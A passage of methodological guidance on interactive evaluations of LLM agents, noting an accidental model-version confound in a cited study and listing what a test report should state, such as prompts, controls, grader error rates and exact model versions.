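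Model versions can differ between conditions by accident. In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, the DeepSeek agents that interacted ran under the name "deepseek-chat", and those that did not ran under "deepseek-v4-flash". The researchers had not recorded the exact versions, so for this model the comparison may mix the effect of interaction with the effect of a different version. Running all conditions during the same days, in random order, protects against this better than finishing one condition before starting the next.

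### What to report

A report on an interactive test should state:

- what changes between neighbouring conditions, with the full prompts;
- which of the four senses of carrying over the test examines, and what margin counts as "the same size";
- who wrote any frozen transcript, and how often verdicts change when a model gets its own recording;
- the results of the no-peer control, with the same number of turns or model calls;
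- the number of conversations, the answers per conversation, the intraclass correlation and the unit of randomisation;
- the tokens allowed and used, with private reasoning counted separately;
- the model behind every simulated user, and the results with at least one other;
- the grader's error rates in each condition, checked against people;
- refusals and signs of suspicion in each condition;
- exact model versions, settings and dates.
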